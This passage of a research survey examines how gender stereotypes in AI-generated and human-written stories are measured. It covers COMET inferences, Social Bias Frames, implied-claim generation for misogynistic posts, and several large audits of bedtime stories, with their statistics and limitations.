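The two figures aren't comparable, though, because the 57% is for a simple model classifying single sentences and the 68.15% is for a much more capable model classifying whole stories. Combining sentences alone could explain a good part of the gap. If a classifier is right 57% of the time for each of five sentences, and its errors are independent, the majority of its five guesses will be right about 63% of the time.

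COMET receives only the anonymised sentences, so any clue to the protagonist's gender in its inferences must already be in those sentences, perhaps in a form that is harder to use. A fairer test would train the same BERT model separately on the anonymised stories and on the inferences.

It is also unclear how balanced the test set behind the 57% accuracy was. If 63.5% of its sentences came from stories about men, the classifier did worse than a program that always answered "male". That would be odd for a trained model, so the set was probably closer to balanced, at least for this classifier. How Huang and colleagues put together the test set for BERT remains unclear.

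The findings about appearance and intellect are better evidence of stereotypes than the classifier's results, because they show what the differences are, and not every reliable difference is a stereotype.

### Stereotypes in the inference engine

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that COMET might introduce gender bias. This is a serious concern because the people who supplied its training data may have stated their prejudices as common sense.

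Such prejudices are easy to find when a model receives the name of a group. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) entered words for nationalities, religions, professions and genders into COMET. Its output included claims that Muslims cause terrorism and that Mexicans cause poverty. The researchers used a classifier to judge whether each statement made a group look good or bad, and it labelled about a quarter of the statements about religious groups negative. That figure is probably too high, because human raters agreed with only about a third of the classifier's negative labels in a test on statements from ConceptNet. In the same test, the classifier still found 70% of the statements that the raters considered prejudiced, whereas a keyword list found about 11%.

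These results are weak evidence about the version of COMET that Huang and colleagues used, because Mehrabi and colleagues tested the version trained on ConceptNet, which contains many statements about groups, and gave it a group's name instead of an event. They also tried to reduce the bias by training COMET only on statements that their classifiers labeled neutral, but this removed some useful knowledge too. According to human raters, the share of neutral output rose from 55.8% to 60.5%, while the quality of the output fell from 55.8% to 49.9%.

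Sotnikova and colleagues tested the version trained on ATOMIC and two other inference models. They placed people from different groups in ordinary situations, such as holding a cup or going for a walk, and the four researchers judged 1,281 of the resulting inferences. About 28% contained a stereotype they recognised, with similar rates for all three models. Stereotypes were less common for gender than for social class, politics or nationality. The rate for "woman" was below 10%, but each group had only about 20 inferences, so this means one or two stereotypes at most. No inferences about a "man" or a "woman" ignored the situation completely, unlike some about refugees and former prisoners.

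The annotators often disagreed about what counts as a stereotype. From "A Cuban person needs help", one model inferred that the person then gets a job. One annotator thought this implied that Cubans have trouble finding work, and another saw no stereotype. When three annotators judged the same inference, they all agreed only 21.8% of the time. This disagreement makes stereotypes in COMET's inferences difficult to count, as it does for stereotypes in stories.

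A more direct test changes only the name. In *Commonsense or Stereotype*, a student project at the University of British Columbia, Huo, Yu and colleagues gave 400 events with male names, female names, unisex names or "PersonX" to a newer version of COMET. They tested two models and found mostly small differences, some of which went against stereotypes. One model used more words about family for women. The other used more words about the home for women and more about money and power for men. But anger words were more common for men in one model and for women in the other. Huo and colleagues tested many word categories and don't mention correcting for this, so some differences may be due to chance.

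Huo and colleagues' most relevant result is that both models' answers for the placeholder "PersonX" were more similar to those for male names than to those for female names. If the original COMET has the same tendency, it may treat an anonymous protagonist somewhat like a man. The researchers report that the difference in similarity is statistically significant but don't give its size.

### What anonymisation does and does not prevent

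Anonymisation prevents characters' names from affecting COMET's inferences. If Tina and Tom each make spaghetti, COMET receives "Protagonist made spaghetti" in both cases and has no basis for describing Tina as caring and Tom as clever. Any difference in the scores has to come from the stories, such as what happens in them or how they describe it.

But sometimes the remaining words reveal the protagonist's gender. COMET started out as a general language model, and it may have learned that someone who puts on a dress is usually a woman. It could then output stereotypes about women, even though the sentence contains no name or pronoun.

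COMET can also associate activities with traits regardless of a character's gender. Suppose it associates baking with kindness and repairing an engine with intelligence. If a model writes more stories about women who bake and men who repair engines, the men will get higher intellect scores, although neither kind of story mentions intelligence. This isn't a flaw if the scores are supposed to measure what the stories convey to readers and most readers make the same association. But if only ATOMIC's crowdworkers make it, the scores mostly describe the crowdworkers. Nobody compared COMET's inferences with those of readers, so we don't know which is true.

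Two pieces of evidence make it unlikely that the inference engine produced the whole pattern. First, Huang and colleagues used the same version of COMET for the generated and the human-written stories, so COMET's associations alone can't explain why the appearance gap was wider in the generated ones. Second, Rashkin and colleagues repeated their film analysis using intentions and reactions written by people, and found similar gender differences. This rules out a quirk of their model, but the human-written descriptions and the model's could still reflect the same stereotypes about activities.

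### After COMET

*COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) introduced COMET's direct successor before Huang and colleagues published their study. It expanded ATOMIC to 1.33 million inferences and 23 relations, including one for what might prevent an event. Crowdworkers removed prejudiced descriptions of people from some of the material taken from ConceptNet. But most of the inferences about social situations came from the original ATOMIC, and the screening the paper describes did not cover those. The larger collection still lacks a relation for the character of the person acted upon, so it would not help with the parking scene.

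Hwang and colleagues compared their model with GPT-3, a general language model more than 400 times its size. GPT-3 received a few examples of the task but no further training, and human raters accepted its answers at a rate about 12 percentage points lower. In 2020, this result favoured specialised inference models. General models are much better now, and a researcher can ask one in ordinary language what a story suggests about each character. The model can process the whole story, including the attendant's job and the boyfriend's lie. It can also describe the woman in the parking scene, for whom COMET had no suitable relation.

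The newer models have gender associations too. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examined sentences that GPT-4 and Llama wrote for a logical inference task. The models received a description of a scene and had to write a statement that followed from it, one that might be true and one that contradicted it. When the scene included a man, "bikini" was among the words most typical of GPT-4's contradictions. When it included a woman, those words included "football", "meeting" and "business". A word needed to occur only three times with a given label to qualify, so a few sentences could be enough. Some of these associations may also be accurate, since men rarely wear bikinis.

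These associations matter more if the researcher gives the model the original story. Names and pronouns make a story easier to follow, but they also let the model interpret the same action differently depending on who performs it. It might describe Tina as devoted and Tom as ambitious for making the same spaghetti dinner. A researcher comparing the descriptions would then find a gender difference even if the stories were identical apart from the names.

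## Having a model write out the implied claim

COMET's inferences describe one character at a time, so researchers have to compare thousands of them before they can say anything about women or men in general. A model can instead write the claim about the group, such as "women can't park" for the parking scene. A reviewer can then reread the scene and judge whether the claim follows from it. A score for power or appearance is much harder to check this way.

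### From a post to a frame

Sap and colleagues designed Social Bias Frames to teach models this task. Each frame has seven parts, which the table shows for a social media post whose writer complains that they can't pronounce Korean artists' names.

| Part | What annotators decide | Answer for this post |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Whether the post could offend anyone | yes |
| Intent | Whether the writer seems to have meant to offend | no |
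| Lewdness | Whether it contains sexual references | no |
| Group implication | Whether it concerns a group, beyond any individual | yes |
| Targeted group | Which group, in their own words | Korean folks |
| Implied statement | What the post suggests about the group, in their own words | have weird names |
| In-group language | Whether the writer seems to belong to the group | no |

Annotators answered the question about groups only if they had marked the post as at least possibly offensive. They then named the group and wrote two to four stereotypes about it. This order saves work on social media posts. But few people would call the parking scene offensive, so its annotation would usually end before anyone wrote down what the scene implies. A researcher using the scheme on bedtime stories would have to drop the offensiveness condition.

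The resulting corpus covers 44,671 posts. About 16,000 come from Reddit, mostly from forums for offensive jokes. About 17,000 come from Twitter, and about 12,000 come from hate sites and banned forums. The corpus contains 34,333 different pairs of a group and an implied claim, covering 1,414 groups.

Three crowdworkers annotated each post. Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on offensiveness and 74% of the time on whether the post concerned a group. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.51 for the first question and 0.48 for the second. For in-group language, pairs agreed 94% of the time but alpha was only 0.17, because workers answered "yes" so rarely that they would have agreed almost as often by chance.

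### Training a model to produce the whole frame

Sap and colleagues trained GPT and GPT-2 on the corpus. They wrote each post and its frame as one sequence, with separators between the parts:

words of the post → not lewd, offensive, not meant to offend, about a group → Korean folks → have weird names → not in-group

Each category answer is a single symbol, while the group and the claim are ordinary words. Training minimises the same quantity as for COMET, but averaged over every item in the sequence, including the words of the post. If a post has no targeted group, the missing parts don't count towards the average. After training, a user enters only the post, and the model continues the sequence.

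The model writes its answers as a single sequence, so the claim can depend on the group it has just named. But the model also labels the post as offensive before it writes the claim, so the label cannot be based on the claim. It also sometimes labels a post inoffensive and then names a group that the post supposedly offends. Sap and colleagues added a step that searched for the most probable consistent set of answers, but this helped only slightly.

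### Generic stereotypes

The best model classified posts fairly well. Its F1 score on the test set was 78.8 out of 100 for offensiveness, 78.6 for intent, 80.7 for lewdness and 69.9 for whether the post concerned a group. About 90% of the posts it called offensive were also offensive according to the annotators, but it missed 30% of the posts they considered offensive.

The model was worse at writing the implied claim than at naming the group. Sap and colleagues compared its text with the annotators' using BLEU, which measures how many of the model's words and word pairs also appear in the human versions. The model scored 77.0 for the group and 52.2 for the implied claim. Even the second score may be too high, because two unrelated claims can both contain "women are". BLEU can also score similar claims too low, since "women can't park" and "women are bad drivers" have only one word in common.

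The examples Sap and colleagues chose for their error analysis are more informative. In one post, a Black student tries to throw a paper ball into the trash and misses, and his teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. The annotators wrote that Black people are good at basketball. The model wrote "black people are trash", apparently taking the insult from the word "trash" in the post, and failed to capture the joke. For a post about Hamas winning an election, the model wrote that Muslims are terrorists, whereas the annotators mentioned authoritarian government.

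Sap and colleagues concluded that the model tended to produce generic stereotypes about whichever group a post mentioned, and that it was right mainly when the claim and the post shared many words. The model could write a full sentence about a group, but, much like a word list, it often relied more on the group's name than on what the post said about the group.

One of the failures is debatable. The writer of the post says that all-female casts bother them but that they never noticed the lack of female characters in hundreds of films they had watched. The implied claims that annotators wrote for the post include "women aren't good actors", while the model identified no claim about a group. Many readers would take the post as a joke about people who complain about all-female casts, in which case the model's answer was reasonable.

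### What newer models write

Later studies have used general language models, which can write an implied claim without special training. Several of these studies test the models on misogynistic posts from the Social Bias Frames corpus and on some of the tweets for which ElSherief and colleagues had also collected implied statements.

Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, asked two small models for the missing premise that leads from a post to its misogynistic conclusion. In a manual check of 150 posts in each language, the models failed to write a correct one for about half of the English posts and two thirds of the Italian ones. One Italian comment compared a singer to Pozzi, meaning the famous porn actress Moana Pozzi. The model interpreted this as a remark about singing because it failed to identify her.

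Muti, Emmery and colleagues (2025), in *The "r" in "woman" stands for rights*, got better results with GPT-4o-mini, whose explanations were correct for 76 of 100 English posts and 62 of 100 Italian ones. However, many of the English posts it got right were fairly explicit, and its explanations were often vague. For example, a comment that a woman "stood on the freeway" like the singer Elodie implies prostitution, but the model wrote only that the text might criticise Elodie's behaviour, an explanation that could fit almost any unkind remark.

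If models fail because they lack background knowledge, supplying it should help. Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues tested this in *RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Their software searched Wikipedia, a slang dictionary and two feminist books for relevant passages and added them to the prompt. One Italian comment criticised Elena Cecchettin, who had spoken publicly after her sister's murder, and praised "dignified silence". Without extra information, the model wrote that women are exploited to attract audiences. With the Wikipedia article about the murder, it wrote that women who speak publicly about their suffering are not dignified, which is much closer to what the comment implied.

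Two annotators rated how well the text supported each explanation, from 0 to 2. For Italian comments, the average was 0.59 without retrieved passages and 0.93 with passages from the feminist books. For English posts, it hardly changed, from 1.35 to 1.36. The comparison is rough because the search found useful passages for only some posts. The annotators were also among the paper's authors, although they didn't know which system had written which explanation. In 61 of 200 judgements on the Italian comments, they rejected every explanation. The search also sometimes matched a word that had little to do with the comment's meaning.

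Another way to help a model is to give it examples of stereotypes about the group. Cuccarini, Draetta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unveiling Stereotypes* for Italian tweets, many of them about migrants. They gave three models the group each tweet targeted and up to 20 stereotypes that annotators had found in other tweets about that group. All three raters judged the models' claims closer to the human-written ones when the models had this information. But the same stereotypes recur in many tweets, so a model could improve its score by copying a common one from the list, which would be another form of the 2020 failure. The result therefore doesn't show that the models understood the individual tweets better.

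The strongest current models probably do better than these, most of which were small even when the researchers tested them. Identifying Moana Pozzi, for instance, depends mainly on how much a model has learned. But greater knowledge may not make a model more careful about what it infers.

### Missing a claim and reading one in

A system that writes implied claims can miss a claim that readers would draw, or add one that they wouldn't. Most of the studies above measure only the first error, because every text in the two misogyny datasets is misogynistic. A model that labeled every text misogynistic would get a perfect detection score. Llama-3.1-8B detected 89% of the Italian comments when Crescenzi and colleagues also gave it the news headline, but its explanations averaged only 0.59 out of 2 on the sample they rated. It seems to have flagged many comments without identifying what was wrong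 with them.

Writing an explanation can cause a model to miss misogyny. In the 2024 study by Muti and colleagues, Llama 3 detected 74% of the Italian comments when it saw a few examples and gave only a label, but 48% when it also had to write the implied assumption. For a comment calling a woman a happy anorexic liar, its explanation was that anorexia affects both men and women, and it labeled the comment not misogynistic. The same reasoning would lead a model to find no stereotype in the parking scene, since men sometimes need help with parking too.

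Datasets that include harmless texts show the opposite error. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) reports that LLaMA-2-7b and Mixtral often classified harmless posts as hateful because the posts mentioned sensitive groups or topics, while GPT-3.5 did not have this tendency. Those models only classified the posts. A system that also explains its decisions can give a convincing justification for a mistake. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), people rated explanations by Claude and Llama-based models. The ratings were high in English and French, around 4 out of 5 or better, but explanations of wrongly flagged texts tended to add irrelevant details to justify the decision. Some raters also said the explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was.

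The wording of the prompt can lead a model to report stereotypes that aren't there. "What stereotype does this story convey?" presupposes that the story conveys one, just as "despite her age" presupposes that age is an obstacle. A model that answers the question as asked will find a stereotype even in a story about a mother making dinner. The prompt should therefore allow the answer "none", and a test set should include enough harmless stories to show whether the model ever gives that answer.

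The risk that a model will read a stereotype into a text is particularly high with fiction, because so many stories contain a woman who cooks, cries or accepts help. A model that knows every common stereotype can connect almost any such story to one of them. The implied claims it writes would then mainly reflect the stereotypes it knows.

### Testing whether the text supports the claim

One test is to change the group in the earlier post. If the writer complained about Polish artists' names instead, the model should write that the implied claim is that Poles have weird names. If it wrote a claim about something other than names, that would suggest it was reacting to the word "Polish".

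This test works less well for the parking scene. If a woman guides a man into the space, most readers will no longer infer anything about a group, because there is no familiar stereotype that men can't park. A model that merely reacts to the word "woman" might also stop producing the claim, so the swap wouldn't distinguish that model from a careful reader.

Removing the key event is more useful here. Suppose the man and the woman simply arrive at a car park together. If the model still writes "women can't park", it has added a claim that the text doesn't imply. A smaller edit can show which details matter. If the woman asks the man to guide her because a wall blocks her view, the claim should become weaker or disappear.

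Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, automate a version of this test for hate speech. Their software finds the words that a model's explanation quotes from the text, masks them, and asks the model again how likely the text is to be hateful. For a text that the model called hateful, the score is

|p(original text) − p(masked text)|.

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6, so the quoted words made a large difference. The software also checks whether the explanation names a protected group. Three annotators judged 600 explanations by GPT-4o on the same two points, and the automatic scores agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

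A high score shows that the words influenced the model's verdict, not that the verdict is correct. One explanation received the maximum score for calling a post hateful because the post used the phrase "white trash", although the post also condemned the Ku Klux Klan and the dataset labelled it non-hateful. The method also needs a phrase to mask. Masking "guides" in the parking scene would remove the event, but so would masking several other ordinary words.

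People are still needed to check whether readers draw the implied claim. They should write down what they think a story implies before they see the model's answer, because a claim can seem obvious once someone has pointed it out. Muti and colleagues compared the implied assumptions that students and an expert had written for the same 75 Italian comments. The wording differed considerably, but an automatic measure of meaning suggested that the writers had reached similar conclusions. Having the same model write and judge the claims would be less convincing, since Liu and Chu (2025) found in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* that language models prefer their own explanations.

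### When readers disagree

Annotators disagree more about implied meaning than about open hostility. In *ParsHate*, the Persian dataset, a majority vote didn't settle the label for about 16% of the implicitly hateful posts, compared with 6% of the explicit ones. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), which covers three languages, reports annotator agreement (alpha) of 0.54 on whether a text contained implicit hate, 0.60 on whether it contained a stereotype, and 0.84 on how broadly it generalised.

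Some of this disagreement is noise, because annotators get tired, overlook a word or understand the instructions differently. Crescenzi and colleagues' two annotators initially had a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.5 on how well the text supported the explanations. After they discussed the cases they disagreed on, clarified the guidelines and relabelled those cases separately, agreement rose to 0.93 for Italian and 0.70 for English. Unclear guidelines probably explain much of the original disagreement, although one annotator may also have persuaded the other.

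Other disagreements occur because one reader knows something that another doesn't. In ParsHate, annotators disagreed most often about posts that relied on a cultural or historical reference. Someone who has never heard of Moana Pozzi cannot see the insult in the comparison with her, and would probably change their mind after looking her up. If 30% of possible annotators know a reference, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen annotators know it is about 22%, so the majority would usually decide, wrongly, that the text implies nothing.

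More information won't settle every disagreement. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which concerns political texts, separates disagreement that better task design could reduce from disagreement that follows annotators' social identities, such as their gender, race or party. Two readers of the parking scene may know the same stereotype about women drivers and still differ on whether the man is being kind or condescending. A woman who often receives unwanted help might notice the condescension sooner. She would then be a better judge of how the scene affects women like her, but the other reading wouldn't be a mistake.

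Choosing annotators from the group concerned helps only up to a point, because its members disagree too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes varied attitudes, even within a community, toward slurs that some members have reclaimed. The pool of annotators still affects what a dataset contains. The Social Bias Frames annotators lived in the United States or Canada and were 82% White, so the corpus mostly records what such readers infer.

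A model trained or prompted to write one claim doesn't show this variation, and it may favour the most common view. *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (2026) found that language models had difficulty reproducing labels based on psychological theory, largely because they reflected mainstream views of misogyny.

Researchers can instead keep the variation in their data. Sap and colleagues compared the model's output with all the claims that annotators had written for a post, and Muti and colleagues treated their experts' conflicting labels as different perspectives. A researcher could report that six of ten readers took a story to imply that women can't park, and say who those six were. This gives a developer more information than a single label, but the developer still has to decide how many readers, and which ones, are enough to justify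 changing the story.

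## What audits of generated stories have found

Audits compare large numbers of generated stories to find out whether a model portrays some groups differently from others. Most audits measure wording, such as how many words about kindness appear in stories for girls. Others cover plot and roles, such as who needs help and who solves the problem. The two methods can give different results. If a story calls a girl "brave" three times but her brother rescues the boat, a word count would still suggest a brave heroine.

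### GPT-3 and the novels behind its prompts

Lucy and Bamman (2021) published an early large audit, *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*. They took single sentences about main characters, none containing "he" or "she", from 402 works of contemporary fiction and had GPT-3 continue each sentence five times. They then compared GPT-3's continuations with the passages that followed the same sentences in the books.

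"Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories" first compares topics, using a statistical method that groups words often found together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. Female characters appeared more often in passages about family, emotions and the body, and male characters in passages about politics, war, sport and crime. The differences in GPT-3's stories closely matched those in human-written books (a correlation of 0.84).

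The opening sentences could explain some of this. A sentence about a general is likely to lead to a war story, and most generals in novels are men. To separate the effect of the opening from that of the character's gender, Lucy and Bamman used the fact that GPT-3 sometimes gave the same character different genders. One sentence about a character called Douloti, for example, led to one story about "him" and another about "her". They paired 7,334 such stories. In the full set, the share of text about family was 1.4 percentage points higher for female characters, but in the paired stories it was 0.7 points higher. The gap for politics shrank from 0.8 points to 0.3, while the gap for appearance barely changed. The openings therefore seem to account for half or more of some differences and very little of others. This is a rough estimate, because the paired stories leave out characters whose names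 already suggested a gender.

Lucy and Bamman also scored the verbs and adjectives attached to each character for appearance, intellect and power. Female characters scored higher on appearance and lower on power, even in the paired stories. Contrary to the stereotype, they usually scored higher on intellect too, but that difference wasn't significant in the paired stories. The later commonsense-inference study of GPT-2 stories found higher intellect scores for men. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the studies used different models and kinds of story, and the later one scored inferences from the text rather than its words. Both studies found higher appearance scores for female characters, which makes that finding more secure.

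Lucy and Bamman found that power scores changed little when a story opened with the character doing something powerful. They identified such openings with the verb lexicon that Sap and colleagues had built for film scripts. Characters who weren't male still seemed less powerful after these openings than the average male character did after any opening. Openings with verbs such as "interpret" or "critique" did raise intellect scores.

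### Who does what in human fairy tales

The adjectives and verbs attached to a character only partly show the character's role. In *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied roles more directly in 278 fairy tales by human authors. Their software identifies the characters and their genders, finds the important verbs, records whether each character acts or is acted upon, and puts each character's events in order. The researchers sorted the verbs into types such as cooking, killing and disobeying authority.

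Male characters accounted for 69% of the 33,577 events. Since men do more of almost everything in these stories, the researchers compared proportions using an odds ratio. If killing made up 20 of every 1,000 events for men and 5 of every 1,000 for women, the odds would be 20/980 and 5/995. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 4.

About a quarter of the 257 combinations of event type and role differed significantly between men and women. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so most of these differences are probably real. Women had 5.0 times the odds of grooming and 2.9 times the odds of cooking, while men had 6.6 times the odds of killing. Women were also about three times as likely to be the recipients in events such as marriage, although they more often did the hugging and kissing.

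Some results went against the stereotypes the researchers had listed in advance. They had classed helping as feminine, but men in the tales helped more often, typically by supporting their mothers or assisting someone on a quest. Women were far more likely to defy authority, with an odds ratio of 6.7. That estimate is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 24.4) because the tales contain only 21 such events, but the result fits a familiar plot in which a daughter disobeys her parents. An audit that counted helping as feminine and defiance as masculine would be wrong about both in these stories.

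Toro Isaza and colleagues also found gender differences in the order of events. Men and women were about equally likely to take, give or receive something, but the odds that cleaning came just before these events were 12.4 times as high for women. This may mean that heroines earn their rewards through housework, although a count of paired events can't establish that one led to the other. Three quarters of the pairs also occurred only 11 times or fewer.

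Fairy tales are a useful comparison for generated bedtime stories because they are a model for the genre, but they are not a fair baseline. Nearly half of the tales in the study are Scandinavian or Celtic, and many are old. The study did not include generated stories, so its results don't show whether language models exaggerate or soften these patterns. In a check of 188 sentences, the study's software correctly identified a character's part in an event 87% of the time. It also treats events that a character only plans as if they had happened.

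### Wording in stories for daughters and sons

A more recent audit, *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), used requests a parent might make, such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." The requests varied the child's gender and the parent's role, nationality, ethnicity or religion, and GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral generated 5,531 stories in response. GPT-4o wrote "The Moon and the Little Star" for a Persian father's daughter and "The Brave Little Sparrow" for his son.

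Two people listed the hero's attributes in 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o did the same for the rest. Attributes related to appearance were 55.26% more common for girls than for boys. Words such as "flower", "garden" and "love" appeared more often in stories for daughters, and "wisdom" and "dragon" in stories for sons. These correlations were weak, at 0.15 or less, so any one word is little help in telling whether a story was for a daughter or a son.

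Rooein and colleagues also ran the stories through Perspective API, a moderation service. The average toxicity score was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They took this to mean that the stories were safe in the usual sense, but warned that an inattentive parent might overlook the implicit biases that remained.

The accuracy of the attribute lists is less clear. The researchers compared lists by converting them into vectors and measuring their similarity, which was 84.5% between the two people and 75.5% between the people and GPT-4o. But "kind and curious" and "gentle and clever" would probably get a fairly high similarity, so these figures don't show how often the lists contained the same attributes.

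A classifier also predicted from each story whether the prompt had mentioned a daughter, a son or just a child. It was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 33.4% for always choosing the most common answer. This is not necessarily evidence of stereotypes, because a story for a daughter often has a heroine, and the classifier could have relied on the word "she".

Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to eight languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Swahili, in *BIASEDTALES-ML*. They generated 349,920 children's stories with three small open models. Another model listed the adjectives that described each hero and the words that described the setting. In every language, both of the larger story models used more adjectives about caring and relating to others in stories for girls. Other differences depended on the model. For boys, Qwen 3 used more words about intellect, especially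 in Arabic and Russian, and Llama 3.1 used more words about agency, especially in Japanese and Spanish.

The settings also differed in Qwen's stories, where "forest" and "river" were more typical for boys, and "kitchen" and "garden" for girls. This is a finding about words, but it probably reflects a difference in plot too, because a hero has more chances of adventure in a forest, such as getting lost or meeting a wolf, than in a kitchen.

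A low bias score can come from poor writing. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, showed almost no difference between boys and girls, but Ouyang and colleagues don't interpret this as fairness. The model had a limited vocabulary and wrote generic stories, so it seems to have lacked the range to describe them differently.

English results also didn't always carry over to other languages. For Llama 3.1, the pattern of differences in English had little in common with those in several other languages, and was sometimes close to the reverse. Two annotators checked the attributes extracted from 800 stories, 100 per language, using translation tools for languages they didn't know. They found that the text at least partly supported 85.6% of the attributes. This check could catch attributes that were wrongly added but not those that were missed, and the extraction could have missed a girl's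 cleverness more often than a boy's.

### Agency and communion words in 62,873 bedtime stories

The largest audit in English is *Once Upon a Bias*. Muthukumarana and colleagues asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. Each prompt named the storyteller (one of 12, such as a mother, uncle or teacher), the family's country of origin (one of 35) and the child's gender. They requested five stories from each model for every combination, or 67,200 stories, and kept 62,873 after removing refusals and failed outputs. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

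Their main measure is a count of words from two published dictionaries. One covers agency, which means acting and achieving, and the other covers communion, which means caring and relating to others. For each dictionary, they compared the rate in stories for sons with the rate in stories for daughters:

G = log(rate for sons / rate for daughters)

This *log-rate ratio* is zero if the rates are equal, positive if the words are more common for sons and negative if they are more common for daughters. Agency words occurred 34.88 times per 1,000 words for sons and 32.14 times for daughters. The ratio of these rates is 1.085, and its natural logarithm is 0.082. Reversing the logarithm gives 8.5% more agency words for sons. For communion, the rates were 46.00 and 49.33, and G was −0.069, or 6.7% fewer communion words for sons.

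Both results are on a log scale, so subtracting −0.069 from 0.082 gives a combined difference of 0.151, which means that the number of agency words per communion word was 16.3% higher for sons. These estimates hardly changed when the researchers compared only stories with the same model, storyteller and country.

The table shows rates per 1,000 words for several categories. The last column shows how well the word counts matched human judgements in a smaller test.

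| Category | Daughters | Sons | Change for sons | Correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% | 0.249 |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% | 0.672 |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% | 0.044 |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% | not tested |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% | not tested |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% | 0.120 |
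| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% | too few words |

The career result is the weakest evidence, although it looks the most dramatic, because the word list has only eight words, which occurred 320 times in the whole collection, and some models never used them.

The other differences are reliable but small. A 150-word story would contain about 5.2 agency words for a son and 4.8 for a daughter. No parent could notice this in one story, but over a year of nightly stories the difference would add up to about 150 agency words out of roughly 1,900. Whether that would affect the child is unknown.

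Stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words than stories for daughters, for all 12 storytellers and all 35 countries. All 15 models with enough usable stories had a higher ratio of agency to communion words for sons, and the difference was significant for 14 of them. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the ratio was about 49% higher for sons.

Models with similar overall scores can have different patterns of word use. GPT-4.1 used almost the same number of agency words for sons and daughters but fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons, with no real difference in communion words. A developer who knew only that both models favoured agency for sons might try to add more active language to daughters' stories. For GPT-4.1, that would not address the difference, which is that sons' stories contain less warmth.

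The storyteller's gender mattered little for agency and communion, but more for words about sociability. Stories for sons had 18% fewer of these words than stories for daughters when the storyteller was male, and 11% fewer when the storyteller was female.

Word counts reveal little about which character has a quality. Words for high morality were 1.7% more common in stories for sons, and words for low morality were 19.0% more common. The counts cover every character, so the heroes of sons' stories may have behaved worse, or they may have faced more villains. The study also varied the child who hears the story, who isn't necessarily the hero, so a daughter's story may be about a boy or a fox.

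Muthukumarana and colleagues also investigated how a model turns the child's gender into different wording. In one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, a classifier could read the child's gender from the model's internal numbers with at least 99.75% accuracy, which isn't surprising because the prompt specifies it. The researchers then replaced some of these numbers with those from the opposite prompt. This changed the use of agency and communion words no more than a random replacement of the same size did. They replaced the numbers for only the last piece of the prompt, so the model may still have picked up the child's gender from the rest.

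### Whether readers see what the word counts show

To test their word counts, Muthukumarana and colleagues had three people read 50 pairs of stories. Both stories in a pair came from the same model and had the same storyteller and country, but one was for a daughter and the other for a son. The readers rated on a five-point scale which story put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, work and family. They judged the whole story, including what the characters did. They agreed well with one another, with alpha values between 0.76 and 0.80 for everything except work, which they could compare in only 13 pairs.

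The researchers then checked whether the pairs with the largest differences in word counts were also the pairs in which readers saw the largest differences. A correlation of 1 would mean that the counts and the readers ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.672 for communion, 0.249 for agency, 0.120 for family and 0.044 for ability. The last three were not clearly different from zero.

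A possible explanation is that stories about caring characters tend to be full of words such as "love", "friend" and "together", whereas agency depends more on events. A girl who unties the boat and rows it home shows initiative even if no word in the sentence is on a word list. A story may also mention "strong winds" and "powerful waves" when the boy in it does nothing.

With only 50 pairs, the correlation of 0.249 for agency is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to about 0.5, by a standard approximation, so word counts might track agency moderately well. For ability, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.3, so a close match is unlikely.

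The stories' short length also makes the test harder. If stories average about five agency words, two of them will often differ by three through chance alone. This noise lowers the correlation for individual pairs, even if the averages over thousands of stories are accurate. It may largely explain the result for family, since the stories average fewer than one family word each. Noise explains less of the agency result, because communion word counts are nearly as noisy and still matched the readers' judgements.

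The 8.5% difference in agency words is therefore solid evidence that models choose different words for sons and daughters, but much weaker evidence that the heroes in sons' stories do more. Muthukumarana and colleagues likewise interpret their large-scale results mainly as differences in language rather than in what protagonists do. The communion result has better support, since readers seem to notice roughly what the dictionary-based count measures.

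The researchers gave the same 50 pairs and similar instructions to a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. Its scores agreed only weakly with the readers' median scores, though a strong language model can follow the plot and might be expected to do better if word counts miss agency. Weighted kappa, which has the same scale as alpha and penalises near misses less than large ones, was between 0.184 and 0.359 for the four well-covered categories. In *DyMT-ESB*, GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, agreed fairly well with annotators, but its task was to find one named stereotype in a chatbot's reply, which is less vague than deciding which of two gentle stories shows slightly more warmth.

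These figures don't prove that the word count judges communion better than the language model does, because they are different statistics. The correlation for word counts depends only on the order of the pairs, whereas kappa also falls if the judge uses the scale differently from people. A judge that ranked the pairs perfectly but exaggerated every difference could still get a low kappa. A fair comparison would use the same statistic for both methods.

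The three readers may also not represent other people well. All were native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25, fluent in English, with backgrounds in engineering. These similarities may have helped them agree with one another. Parents, or readers from the countries named in the prompts, might have judged the stories differently, which could have raised or lowered their agreement with the model.

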